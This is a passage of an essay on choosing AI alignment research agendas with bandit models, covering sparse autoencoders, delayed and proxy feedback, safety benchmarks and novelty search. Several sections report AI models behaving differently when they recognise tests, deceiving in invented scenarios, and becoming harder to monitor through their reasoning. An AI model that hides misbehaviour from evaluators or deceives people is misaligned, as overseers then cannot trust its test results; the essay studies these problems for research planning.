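At 20%, B's index is much lower than the 2.86 it had when its quality was permanent. A success now lasts only five years on average, and B may improve while the funder works on A. But 1.13 is still above 1, so the funder should try B at once. (A's steady payoff of 1 works exactly like a subsidy of 1 for leaving B idle, so the Whittle rule gives the best plan in this case.)

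If B turns out to be inapplicable, it has a 10% chance of being applicable the following year, and its index is 0.40. The index rises to 0.88 a year later and 1.28 the year after that. The funder should therefore spend two years on A and then try B again. A funder that cared only about the current payoff would wait three years, until B's chance passed 25%.

| Plan | Discounted value |
|---|---|
| A forever | 10.0 |
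| B until its first bad year, then A forever | 11.2 |
| B forever, whatever happens | 11.9 |
| B, with two years on A after each bad year | 14.2 |

Giving up on B permanently is worse here than never giving up on it. The funder that abandons B responds correctly to the evidence at first, but then assumes that evidence will always hold.

Methods that work can also stop working. If a developer adopted a working method three years ago and has not tested it since, there is a 44% chance that it no longer works. The chance is already 20% after one year, so an annual check is worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth of the harm from relying on a broken method for a year.

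### Sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's retreat

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then gave them lower priority in 2025. One reason was an experiment by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's internal activity, detected these requests almost perfectly. Detectors built from autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

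Smith and colleagues did not consider this result sufficient on its own, but parallel work supported the same conclusion. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. Smith's team moved on to comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. It said it might return to autoencoders if someone found a particularly important and tractable research direction or made significant progress on the tool's core problems.

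Work on the agenda continued. The team itself released a new set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives a surge of recent work using such tools as the reason. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that fundamental research on autoencoders remained a low priority. Anthropic's researchers were still developing new types of autoencoder in June 2026, according to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

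One of the negative results also looked different after a retest. Earlier work had found that autoencoders were poor at steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its internal activity. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose which features to alter and set the steering strength separately for each one. Autoencoders then came close to a standard method of fine-tuning, though they did not match telling the model what to write about. The test covered only features that had passed a strict selection, so it shows what the best features can do.

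This improvement came from a better method rather than from AI progress, since Jørgensen and Hansen used the older Gemma 2 model. The cause matters little to a funder that has left an agenda, however, because other organisations can make the agenda more useful while the funder is not working on it.

Better AI models did change the value of other interpretability work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that newer models show behaviour worth studying that earlier ones did not, and that most existing techniques struggle with long reasoning and complex environments. When the best available test problems are very limited, the team usually advises waiting for more capable models. An agenda limited in this way becomes more promising as models improve, even if nobody works on it.

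The same document describes alignment tests that became misleading without anyone changing them. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers used steering to partly suppress that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Research on steering had become more useful because it could expose this problem.

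*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described models' visible reasoning as an opportunity for safety research that might be fragile. That reasoning was becoming less dependable as an object of study by late 2026, when *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening.

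### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A theoretical agenda can lose the assumption it rests on in a day. Since 1999, computer scientists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many problems have no fast solution. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a computer-checkable version.

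In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow lists some of the results that depended on the hypothesis. One was that no method for finding k points in a network that are all connected to each other could do fundamentally better than checking every group of k points. Fortnow stresses that such results may still be true, but they now need another argument. The proof that restless bandits are hard does not use the hypothesis, so it is unaffected.

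The refutation changed the value of some agendas much more than others. Deriving further results from the hypothesis lost most of its value. Looking for faster algorithms became more attractive for some problems, but Fortnow notes that the new algorithm gives nothing new for others, such as the travelling salesman problem. Little has changed so far for practical computing. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

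### Estimating how fast agendas change

The most direct way to estimate the transition rates is to repeat the same test on the same agendas. Suppose a funder retests 20 rejected agendas after a year and finds that two now work. The estimated chance of revival is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. The next table shows how much that uncertainty matters if the other assumptions about B stay the same.

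| Chance per year that an inapplicable B becomes applicable | Best time to spend on A before retesting |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 year |
| 10% | 2 years |
| 5% | 4 years |
| Below 2% | Never retest |

The funder's data are therefore compatible with both retesting every other year and never retesting. Historical records would give a larger sample, but probably a biased one. Researchers tend to return to an abandoned agenda when they have reason to think it has improved, so the recorded retests would overstate how often agendas revive.

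The funder can avoid much of this problem by making retests shorter. In the table, each one takes a full year. Google DeepMind's interpretability team aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. A reliable two-week test of B would be worth repeating every year even if the chance of revival were only about 0.4%. Cheaper AI labour could make such tests practical for more agendas.

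A funder could also try to derive the rates from the general pace of AI progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If that means two years of change now happen in one, the chance that an applicable agenda stays applicable for a year falls from 80% to 66%, and the chance that an inapplicable one revives rises from 10% to 17%. The best wait before retesting B then falls from two years to one.

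This adjustment assumes that an agenda's value changes in step with AI capabilities, which the cases above only partly support. Autoencoder steering improved on an old model, and a single proof undermined the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The direction of change may be easier to predict than its speed. UK AISI warned in May 2026 that AI systems would likely become harder to oversee, yet Taylor and colleagues found in December that some of the relevant properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

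Shared causes make the rates even harder to estimate. If one new model or proof changes ten agendas at once, a funder who counts ten separate transitions will be far too confident in the estimated rates. "Applicable" also has to be defined for a particular use. Autoencoders, for example, failed to beat simple probes at detecting harmful requests but remained useful for discovering unexpected features of a model.

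A constant yearly rate is therefore better for setting a default retest date than for predicting the result. A funder can bring the date forward after a relevant event, such as the release of a much more capable model or progress on the obstacle that stopped the work. This is easiest if, when setting the agenda aside, the funder records exactly what went wrong and what would have to change, as Smith and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders.

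## Payoffs that arrive late or cannot be observed

In a bandit model, a funder learns about an agenda by observing the payoff from each year of work. In research, the payoff may come years later. The funder may see only a proxy, an observable measure that stands in for the payoff, or nothing that distinguishes a good agenda from a worthless one.

### Results that arrive late

Suppose again that the funder has ten years and that one year of work settles whether B is good, but the answer takes d more years to arrive. The funder works on A while it waits, because A is worth more on present evidence. Its average total is:

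0.8 + d + 1.6 × (9 − d) = 15.2 − 0.6d

The year on B is worth 0.8, a wait of d years yields d, and each year after the answer arrives is worth 1.6. Each year of delay therefore reduces the total by 0.6, the value of perfect information for one year. With a delay of eight years, the plan still yields 10.4, compared with 10 from A alone. With a delay of nine years, it yields 9.8, which is 0.2 less than A alone, because the answer arrives too late to be used.

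An uncertain horizon has a similar effect. If the hazard rate is 60% a year, as in the shortest AI forecast considered earlier, trying B is worthwhile only if the delay is about two years or less.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved a general bound for bandits in which each arm's odds stay the same:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ_i × G_i

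Here Δ_i is how much worse arm i is than the best arm, and G_i is the expected maximum number of results from arm i that the funder is waiting for at once. The method runs an ordinary bandit rule and repeats its latest choice until a result for that arm comes in, and these repeats cause the extra regret. If no result takes more than eight periods, each arm adds at most 8Δ_i, however long the horizon. But if no results return before the end, G_i can be as large as the number of periods, and the bound grows in proportion to time.

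Delay increases the regret bound more when payoffs can change in any way from one period to the next. The method then runs several copies of the rule, so that each copy sees the result of its last choice before it chooses again. Each copy learns from only a fraction of the periods, and the delay multiplies the regret bound instead of adding to it. If the bound normally grows with the square root of time, a delay of eight periods triples it. These are upper bounds, and Joulani and colleagues had no proof that delay must increase a bandit player's regret this much.

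### Weak proxies

A proxy can arrive on time and still tell the funder little. The standard pilot of B had an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of 0.34 per unit. Suppose the pilot instead measures a proxy that gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether B is good or worthless. A positive result raises the probability that B is good from 20% to only 27%, just above the 25% at which the funder would switch. EVSI falls to:

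0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.04

If the pilot takes 10 units of effort, the funder needs more than 260 units in total to justify it, compared with about 39 for the standard pilot.

| Accuracy in both directions | EVSI per unit | Total effort needed to justify a 10-unit pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 0.04 | 260 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 66 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 41 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 32 |

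Repeating the pilot helps only if the errors are independent from one run to the next. With nine independent pilots, each 60% accurate, the majority result would be right 73% of the time, and the nine together would be worth 0.23 per unit before costs. If the errors arise because the proxy measures the wrong thing, all nine pilots will have the same error, and together they will be worth no more than one.

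### When a surrogate is valid

Medical researchers often use an early measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, as a surrogate for a later outcome, such as survival. In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed conditions for a valid surrogate. The central one is that, once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help them predict the final outcome. The treatment's whole effect must therefore pass through the surrogate. A guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

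A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still do harm overall, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* explains. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs reduced irregular beats. But in a trial of 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack, those who took the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death of those on placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

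Economists combine several early measurements into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, applied this to a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the method:

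- The experiment compares similar groups.
- Prentice's condition holds, so the treatment affects the final outcome only through the surrogates.
- The surrogates predict the final outcome equally well in the experiment and in the data that analysts used to build the index.

Online platforms have tested many surrogates against later results. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 experts, who mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality checks, including one for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users, whose activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing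 replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

Research on aligning much more capable AI has no such experiment to draw on. Nobody can compare today's test results with the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist, so funders cannot check the third assumption. They can check a weaker version by asking whether tests on one generation of models predicted how the next behaved.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

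A common proxy in AI safety is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

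| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46% |
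| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so developers could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

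This makes a benchmark weaker evidence about an agenda. Suppose the standard pilot of B relies on a benchmark, and 30% of the time a more capable model raises the score enough to produce a positive result whether or not B works. EVSI then falls from 0.34 to 0.18, and it would reach zero if this happened 63% of the time.

The funder can avoid the problem by comparing the same model with and without the new technique. The Brier score, a measure of calibration, can work well in this comparison, but across different language models it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will keep to comparisons within one model, and prefer benchmarks designed to exclude capability.

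A safety property that correlates strongly with capabilities can still be important, although it may improve without dedicated funding as models become more capable. Nor is a benchmark necessarily good because its correlation is low. The study left out transparency and hidden malicious behaviours, which had no well-established benchmarks, so it cannot help a funder judge most interpretability research.

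Two years later, a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern across 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. Tests of refusal were an exception, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept they were supposed to measure did.

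Safety benchmarks also measure more than one property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight of them, applied to 134 models, measured three separate abilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. A funder who chooses agendas by a general "safety score" may therefore reward several different things, some of which conflict.

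### When no feedback distinguishes the options

Partial monitoring is a general model of repeated decisions in which the feedback may not reveal the payoff. One table gives the payoff for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives the signal the decision-maker sees. A bandit is the special case in which the signal is the payoff of the chosen action. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced the version with finitely many actions and outcomes in 2001, according to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012).

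*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) proves that every such game belongs to one of four classes. The table gives an example of each, assuming that B's payoff can vary between rounds. Regret here means worst-case regret under the best possible strategy, ignoring constants and minor factors.

| Class | Example | Regret over n rounds | Increase if n is eight times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A is always better than B | 0 | None |
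| Easy | The funder sees the payoff of the agenda it works on | √n | 2.8 times |
| Hard | Only a separate pilot, which earns nothing, reveals B's payoff | n^(2/3) | 4 times |
| Hopeless | Nothing reveals B's payoff | n | 8 times |

In the hard example, the funder loses about M by running M rounds of pilots. Its estimate of B then has an error of about 1/√M, which can lead to a further loss of about n/√M over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal when M is n^(2/3).

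*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) describes a game as hopeless when at least two options could each be the best and the decision-maker cannot tell them apart. If B is permanently good or permanently worthless and the funder never finds out which, always choosing A loses 3 a year when B is good, and always choosing B loses 1 a year when it is worthless. Putting three quarters of the effort into B and the rest into A gives the smallest worst-case loss, which is 0.75 a year in either case.

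"Hopeless" describes the worst case, and a funder can still act sensibly on its prior. If B has a 20% chance of being good, the funder should choose A. Trying B for a year first would no longer help, because the funder would not see the result.

### Studying an agenda without working on it

One objection to bandit models of research is that they treat learning about a problem and working on it as the same action. Suppose a player has two slot machines and never sees the payouts. Each machine has a 10% chance of being a type that always pays, and otherwise it never pays. The first machine has a model number that the player can use to find out its type, but the second has no markings. Most likely, the player discovers that the first machine never pays. The player should then keep using the second, which still has a 10% chance of paying, even though using it teaches the player nothing.

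An agenda can similarly remain on a funder's list because no available test could have ruled it out. The agenda may still be the best choice, but continuing to fund it is not exploration. The problem is most serious when there are few options. A player with 20 identifiable machines would have an 88% chance of finding one that paid, and could ignore the unmarked machine.

Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, analyse a model in which payoffs are hidden but a decision-maker can study one project while working on another. Suppose that if B is good, proving it takes two years of study on average, and that the interest and hazard rates sum to 25%. If the funder can study B only by working on it, it should work on B when the chance that B is good is above 10%, as in the earlier breakthrough model. If it can study B separately, the cut-off for working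 on B rises to 25%.

At 20%, the funder should therefore work on A and study B at the same time. This is worth 1.4 a year on average, compared with 1.16 if the funder has to work on B to learn about it. Part of the gain comes from assuming that studying B takes no resources away from A. The funder also no longer risks permanently abandoning a good B.

No index like Gittins's can determine which of two uncertain projects to study. In an example with three agendas, conclusive results arrive equally often whether an agenda is good or worthless.

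| Agenda | Chance of being good | Value per year if good | Average value | Results per year of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | 8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| F | 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 1 |
| G | 60% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3 |

The funder works on whichever available agenda has the higher average value. The benefit of studying an agenda depends on how often a result would change that choice and how much the change would help.

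- With E and F, it works on F but studies E. A good E would add 6, so studying E scores 1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Studying F scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because the funder would switch to E if F were worthless.
- With F and G, it studies F, which scores 0.45. Studying G scores nothing, because even a good G is worth less than F's average.
- With E and G, it studies G, which scores 0.96 because results come quickly. Studying E scores 0.71.

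An index would have to be higher for E than for F, higher for F than for G, and higher for G than for E, which is impossible. The value of studying an agenda depends on which other agendas the funder could work on.

### How informative intermediate evidence is in alignment

Alignment researchers can study an agenda before its final payoff arrives. They can build a "model organism" by training a model to have a known flaw, such as a tendency to deceive. In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers can also test predictions about current models.

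A planted flaw lets researchers measure how often a method succeeds and how often it raises a false alarm. The main uncertainty is whether the result applies to flaws that arise naturally in more capable systems. Suppose an audit is as accurate as the standard pilot if its results transfer, and if they don't, it comes back positive 22% of the time whether or not B works. With a 50% chance of transfer, EVSI is 0.15, and a 10-unit audit is worth running if total effort exceeds about 78 units. The audit has no value if the chance of transfer is below about 11%.

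Easy tests can help rule agendas out. If every good agenda passes a test and half of the worthless ones do too, passing raises B's chance of success only from 20% to 33%, while failing reduces it to zero. The test is still worth 0.20 per unit. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders had a similar use.

A model's success on one kind of safety test may be weak evidence that it will avoid a different kind of failure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) adjusted for general knowledge and found that models that did well on AgentHarm, which measures whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, also tended to resist jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement was likely because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The correlation between doing well on AgentHarm and avoiding blackmail and leaks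 in fictional scenarios was only 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero among 19 models.

The hardest case is a deceptive model that behaves well in every test, because it gives researchers the same feedback as a safe model. With behavioural tests alone, the game is hopeless. Interpretability could provide a different signal, as steering did in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A method that reliably told the two models apart would change the game from hopeless to hard.

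## Search for research directions that are not yet on the list

In *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?*, the cosmologist David Hogg (2009) compared a scientist choosing a project to a gambler facing many levers. He added that the comparison fails because the levers' payoffs change with circumstances and new levers appear as scientific opportunities arise. Restless bandits allow for changing payoffs. But the models so far all start from a fixed list of agendas, just as Zhuo's study of protein labs took the list of proteins as given.

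### New agendas that arrive over time

Whittle (1981), in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits*, proved that the Gittins index policy is still optimal for dividing effort among projects when new ones continually appear. A funder using this policy calculates an index for each new agenda and switches to it if that index is the highest.

The funder can choose among its current agendas without knowing when the next one will arrive or how good it will be. It can switch as soon as a better one appears, and the agenda it leaves will stay as it was.

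This holds only if new agendas arrive whatever the funder does. In practice, work on one agenda often leads to another. Suppose each year of work on agenda A also has a 10% chance of revealing an agenda like B, which would take one more year of work to settle. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's index rises from 1 to 1.37.

A funder can also pay people to look for new agendas, and treat the search as another arm. Suppose it has only A, and a year of searching yields nothing except perhaps an agenda like B. The search is then worthwhile if the chance of finding one is above about 21%. The funder therefore needs to know how often searches succeed and how good the finds usually are. The threshold also depends on the horizon. At a hazard rate of 60% a year, a year-long search would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to find an agenda like B.

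### More options than anyone can try

Hogg thought that cosmology has far more good ideas than researchers have time to explore. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) analysed this situation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*. They count a problem as many-armed when it has at least √T options, where T is the number of rounds. If each grant is one round, Arb Research's list of about 70 alignment agendas is many-armed for any funder that will make fewer than about 4,900 grants.

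With so many options, even trying each one once can cost too much. The funder should instead pick some at random and ignore the rest. How many it should pick depends on how common the near-best options are. Suppose the highest possible payoff is 1, and the chance that an option comes within ε of it is proportional to ε^κ, where κ is at least 1. Trying m options costs about m. The best of them falls short of 1 by about m^(−1/κ), which costs T × m^(−1/κ) over all the rounds. These two costs are equal when:

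m = T^(κ/(κ+1))

With 10,000 rounds, the funder should try about 100 options if κ is 1 and about 460 if κ is 2, because near-best options are rarer when κ is 2.

Bayati and colleagues found that a greedy rule often works well on such a sample. It tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the best average so far. In their simulations, it beat both upper-confidence-bound rules and Thompson sampling, which spent too long on poor options.

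A greedy rule can abandon a good option after one unlucky result, but this matters less when there are many other good options. Suppose a funder drops any agenda whose first result is discouraging, which happens to 20% of good agendas. If the list contains one good agenda, the funder has a 20% chance of dropping it, but if it contains ten, the chance of dropping them all is about one in 10 million. In a test on real data, the greedy rule did much worse with eight options than with 300.

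In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor and Louëdec (2021) proved similar results for infinitely many options. They also found that the greedy rule's theoretical disadvantage is smaller over shorter horizons, so the rule may suit a funder that expects AI to arrive soon.

Both analyses rely on many options being almost as good as the best. If 100 agendas have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best is only about 0.01 better than the runner-up on average. But under the Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5, the best is typically worth 59% more than the runner-up, however many agendas there are, so dropping it by mistake would lose a lot of value.

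### Combining old ideas

New options can also come from combining old ones. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models economic growth by treating new ideas as combinations of existing ones, much as a plant breeder crosses varieties to create better ones. Each successful combination can then be used in further combinations.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of agendas. Seventy agendas form 2,415 pairs and 54,740 groups of three. A funder able to assess 100 combinations a year would need about 24 years for the pairs alone. *Recombinant Growth* therefore concludes that the ultimate limit on economic growth is people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not their ability to generate them.

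This is a reason for a funder to spend on assessing ideas as well as on finding them. But the funder cannot tell from the number of combinations how many are good, so it would have to test a sample.

### Searching without an objective

Even a funder with plenty of new ideas may choose badly among them if it favours those that seem closest to its goal. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that ambitious goals can mislead a search because the steps that lead to them often do not resemble them. They give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers outward, so that they must first push them further in to escape. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious a goal is, the less informative it is to measure progress towards it.

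Collecting more data cannot correct a measure of progress that favours dead ends. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed rewarding behaviour for being new instead. Their method, novelty search, evolves a population of candidates, such as programs that control a robot:

1. Run each candidate and record what it does, for example where the robot ends up.
2. Measure how far this behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
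3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a set threshold.
4. Make altered copies of the most novel candidates, and repeat.

The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ_k:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ_i)

This score does not depend on the goal. The program uses the goal only as a stopping condition, ending the search when a candidate reaches it.

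Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. They compared it with rewarding robots for finishing near the goal and with selecting robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze.

| Maze | Reward for novelty | Reward for closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
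| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

(Another passage of the paper gives 4 of 40 for closeness to the goal on the hard maze.) In the medium maze, rewarding closeness worked every time but took three times as many trials as rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, it did no better than random selection, because robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it.

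### Objections to novelty search

Because a maze is a small, artificial problem, Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Controllers from novelty search walked significantly further than those evolved to walk far. This task is harder, but a simulator can still run it thousands of times. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze, which would take one team about 1,350 years if each trial were a two-week test of a research direction.

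Another objection is that there may be endless possible novelties. Removing two walls let the robots wander into empty space, where almost any finishing point was new, and the success rate fell from 98% to 5%. Lehman and Stanley reply that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better in that maze. They found that novelty search still worked in the enclosed maze when they described each robot's path with 400 numbers instead of two. They suggest this was because their method starts with simple neural networks and gradually makes them more complex, so the robots try simple behaviour first. Research proposals have no such walls or ordering, so a funder that rewarded novelty alone could receive endless proposals that were original but irrelevant.

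Searching for novelty also requires deciding what counts as novel. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots could finish in very different places at the same distance from the goal. Comparing robots by where they finished worked well, partly because the task was to reach a particular place. In alignment, nobody knows which differences between research agendas are similarly relevant.

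Woolley and Stanley proposed a partial remedy, in which a person picks out interesting behaviour while novelty search supplies new candidates. Language models could perhaps play either role, proposing sensible variations or judging which ones are interesting. But the search would then depend on what the models rate as interesting. PrimeScientist, the AI research system described earlier, uses scores to guide its search instead, so a misleading score could trap it as one trapped the robots.

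### The Refine incubator

In 2022 the AI alignment company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month paid programme meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. One reason for the programme, according to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, was that newcomers working alone struggled to get any feedback.

According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, none of the five participants met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but the ideas were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had published about 25 posts.

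The organiser blamed Refine's design. Refine had advertised mainly on websites and discussion groups used by people already interested in AI safety, so it was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. It also gave participants too little early practice in finding flaws in existing ideas about alignment.

Conjecture planned no second cohort, partly because other training programmes had improved. The organiser had also come to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it leaves them to work out what would solve alignment. The organiser thought this approach might be right if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no plan of their own, but already led a team at Conjecture working on that question.

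Five people are too few to show whether this kind of search works. Under the earlier figures for agendas A and B, and ignoring the cost of running the programme, three months of one person's time would be well spent if it had about a 5% chance of producing an agenda like B. At that rate, a group of five would produce no such agenda about 77% of the time.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio is a software company that funds alignment research with income from client work (80,000 Hours, *AE Studio*). In December 2023, it argued that the field's main agendas might be local maxima, which small changes cannot improve even though much better approaches exist elsewhere. It proposed taking "many shots on goal" and listed ten ideas, including copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy and using brain signals to train AI. It also planned prizes for other people's ideas and an analysis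 of alignment writing to find neglected areas.

One idea on the list led to a method called self-other overlap. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process statements about themselves and about others more similarly. They asked each model which room it would recommend to a burglar who wanted the same valuable object as the model. Deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in the smallest model, and from 100% to 9% and 3% in two larger ones. In a treasure-hunt scenario, the larger models stopped deceiving altogether, but the smallest still did so almost every time. Because the scenarios are short and invented, the results show that the idea deserved a test but not that it would prevent deception in practice.

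*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) also came from a direction that was not among the ten. The researchers trained models to store knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as virology, in separate modules that a developer can switch off. One training run replaced five, and the models were about as resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge as models that had never seen the data. The method is also an example of recombination, because it combines three existing techniques.

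*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time staff work on the programme, compared with more than 500 on iterative alignment. AE Studio still defends the strategy by arguing that trying many ideas, each with a small chance of success, makes it much more likely that one will work. If 50 ideas each have an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. But if all 50 rely on the same assumption, which is only 50% likely to be true, and each has a 4% chance if the assumption holds, the chance of at least one success falls to 44%. AE Studio lists the papers it has published but not the ideas it has dropped, so outsiders cannot calculate its success rate.

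One response to the agenda, *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, warns that making many bets is safe only if the harm from each one is limited. This matters for alignment because a new technique could also make dangerous systems more capable.

AE Studio's supporters can point to scientists whose colleagues wrongly rejected their ideas. *Science advances one funeral at a time* lists several, including Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move. A commenter replied that experts also reject many exciting ideas that turn out to be false, and that researchers need better ways to tell the two apart, not lower standards. A reader of AE Studio's *The Neglected Approaches Approach* suggested that language-model agents would eventually be the best way to find neglected ideas. Such agents could produce more candidates, but if Weitzman is right about the bottleneck, someone would still have to assess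 them.

### A budget for directions nobody has named

A funder cannot assign a prior to an agenda that nobody has thought of. Hogg points out that scientists face the same difficulty with theories. Bayes' rule leads them to the true theory only if that theory is among those they are comparing, and no list of theories is ever complete. A funder could reserve a probability of, say, 10% for "something else", but it could not calculate how new evidence should change that figure, because an unnamed agenda yields no predictions.

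The funder can at least estimate how likely a search must be to succeed for it to be worthwhile. Suppose it spends 5% of its effort for ten years looking for new directions instead of working on A. The most it can lose is 0.5 units. If it found an agenda worth 4 units a year after five years, it would gain 15 units. The search would therefore be worthwhile if it had at least about a 3% chance of such a find. This supports a small search effort but doesn't determine its exact size, because a funder who imagines a more valuable discovery can justify a larger one.

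Records of past proposals provide firmer evidence. Suppose a funder has received 200 proposals, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed, then gives a 30/200 = 15% chance that the next proposal will be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't measure quality, so the funder would also need to record how earlier proposals of new kinds performed. It also applies only to proposals from the same sources. A funder that recruits from the same few websites, as Refine did, may see few new directions even if many exist elsewhere.

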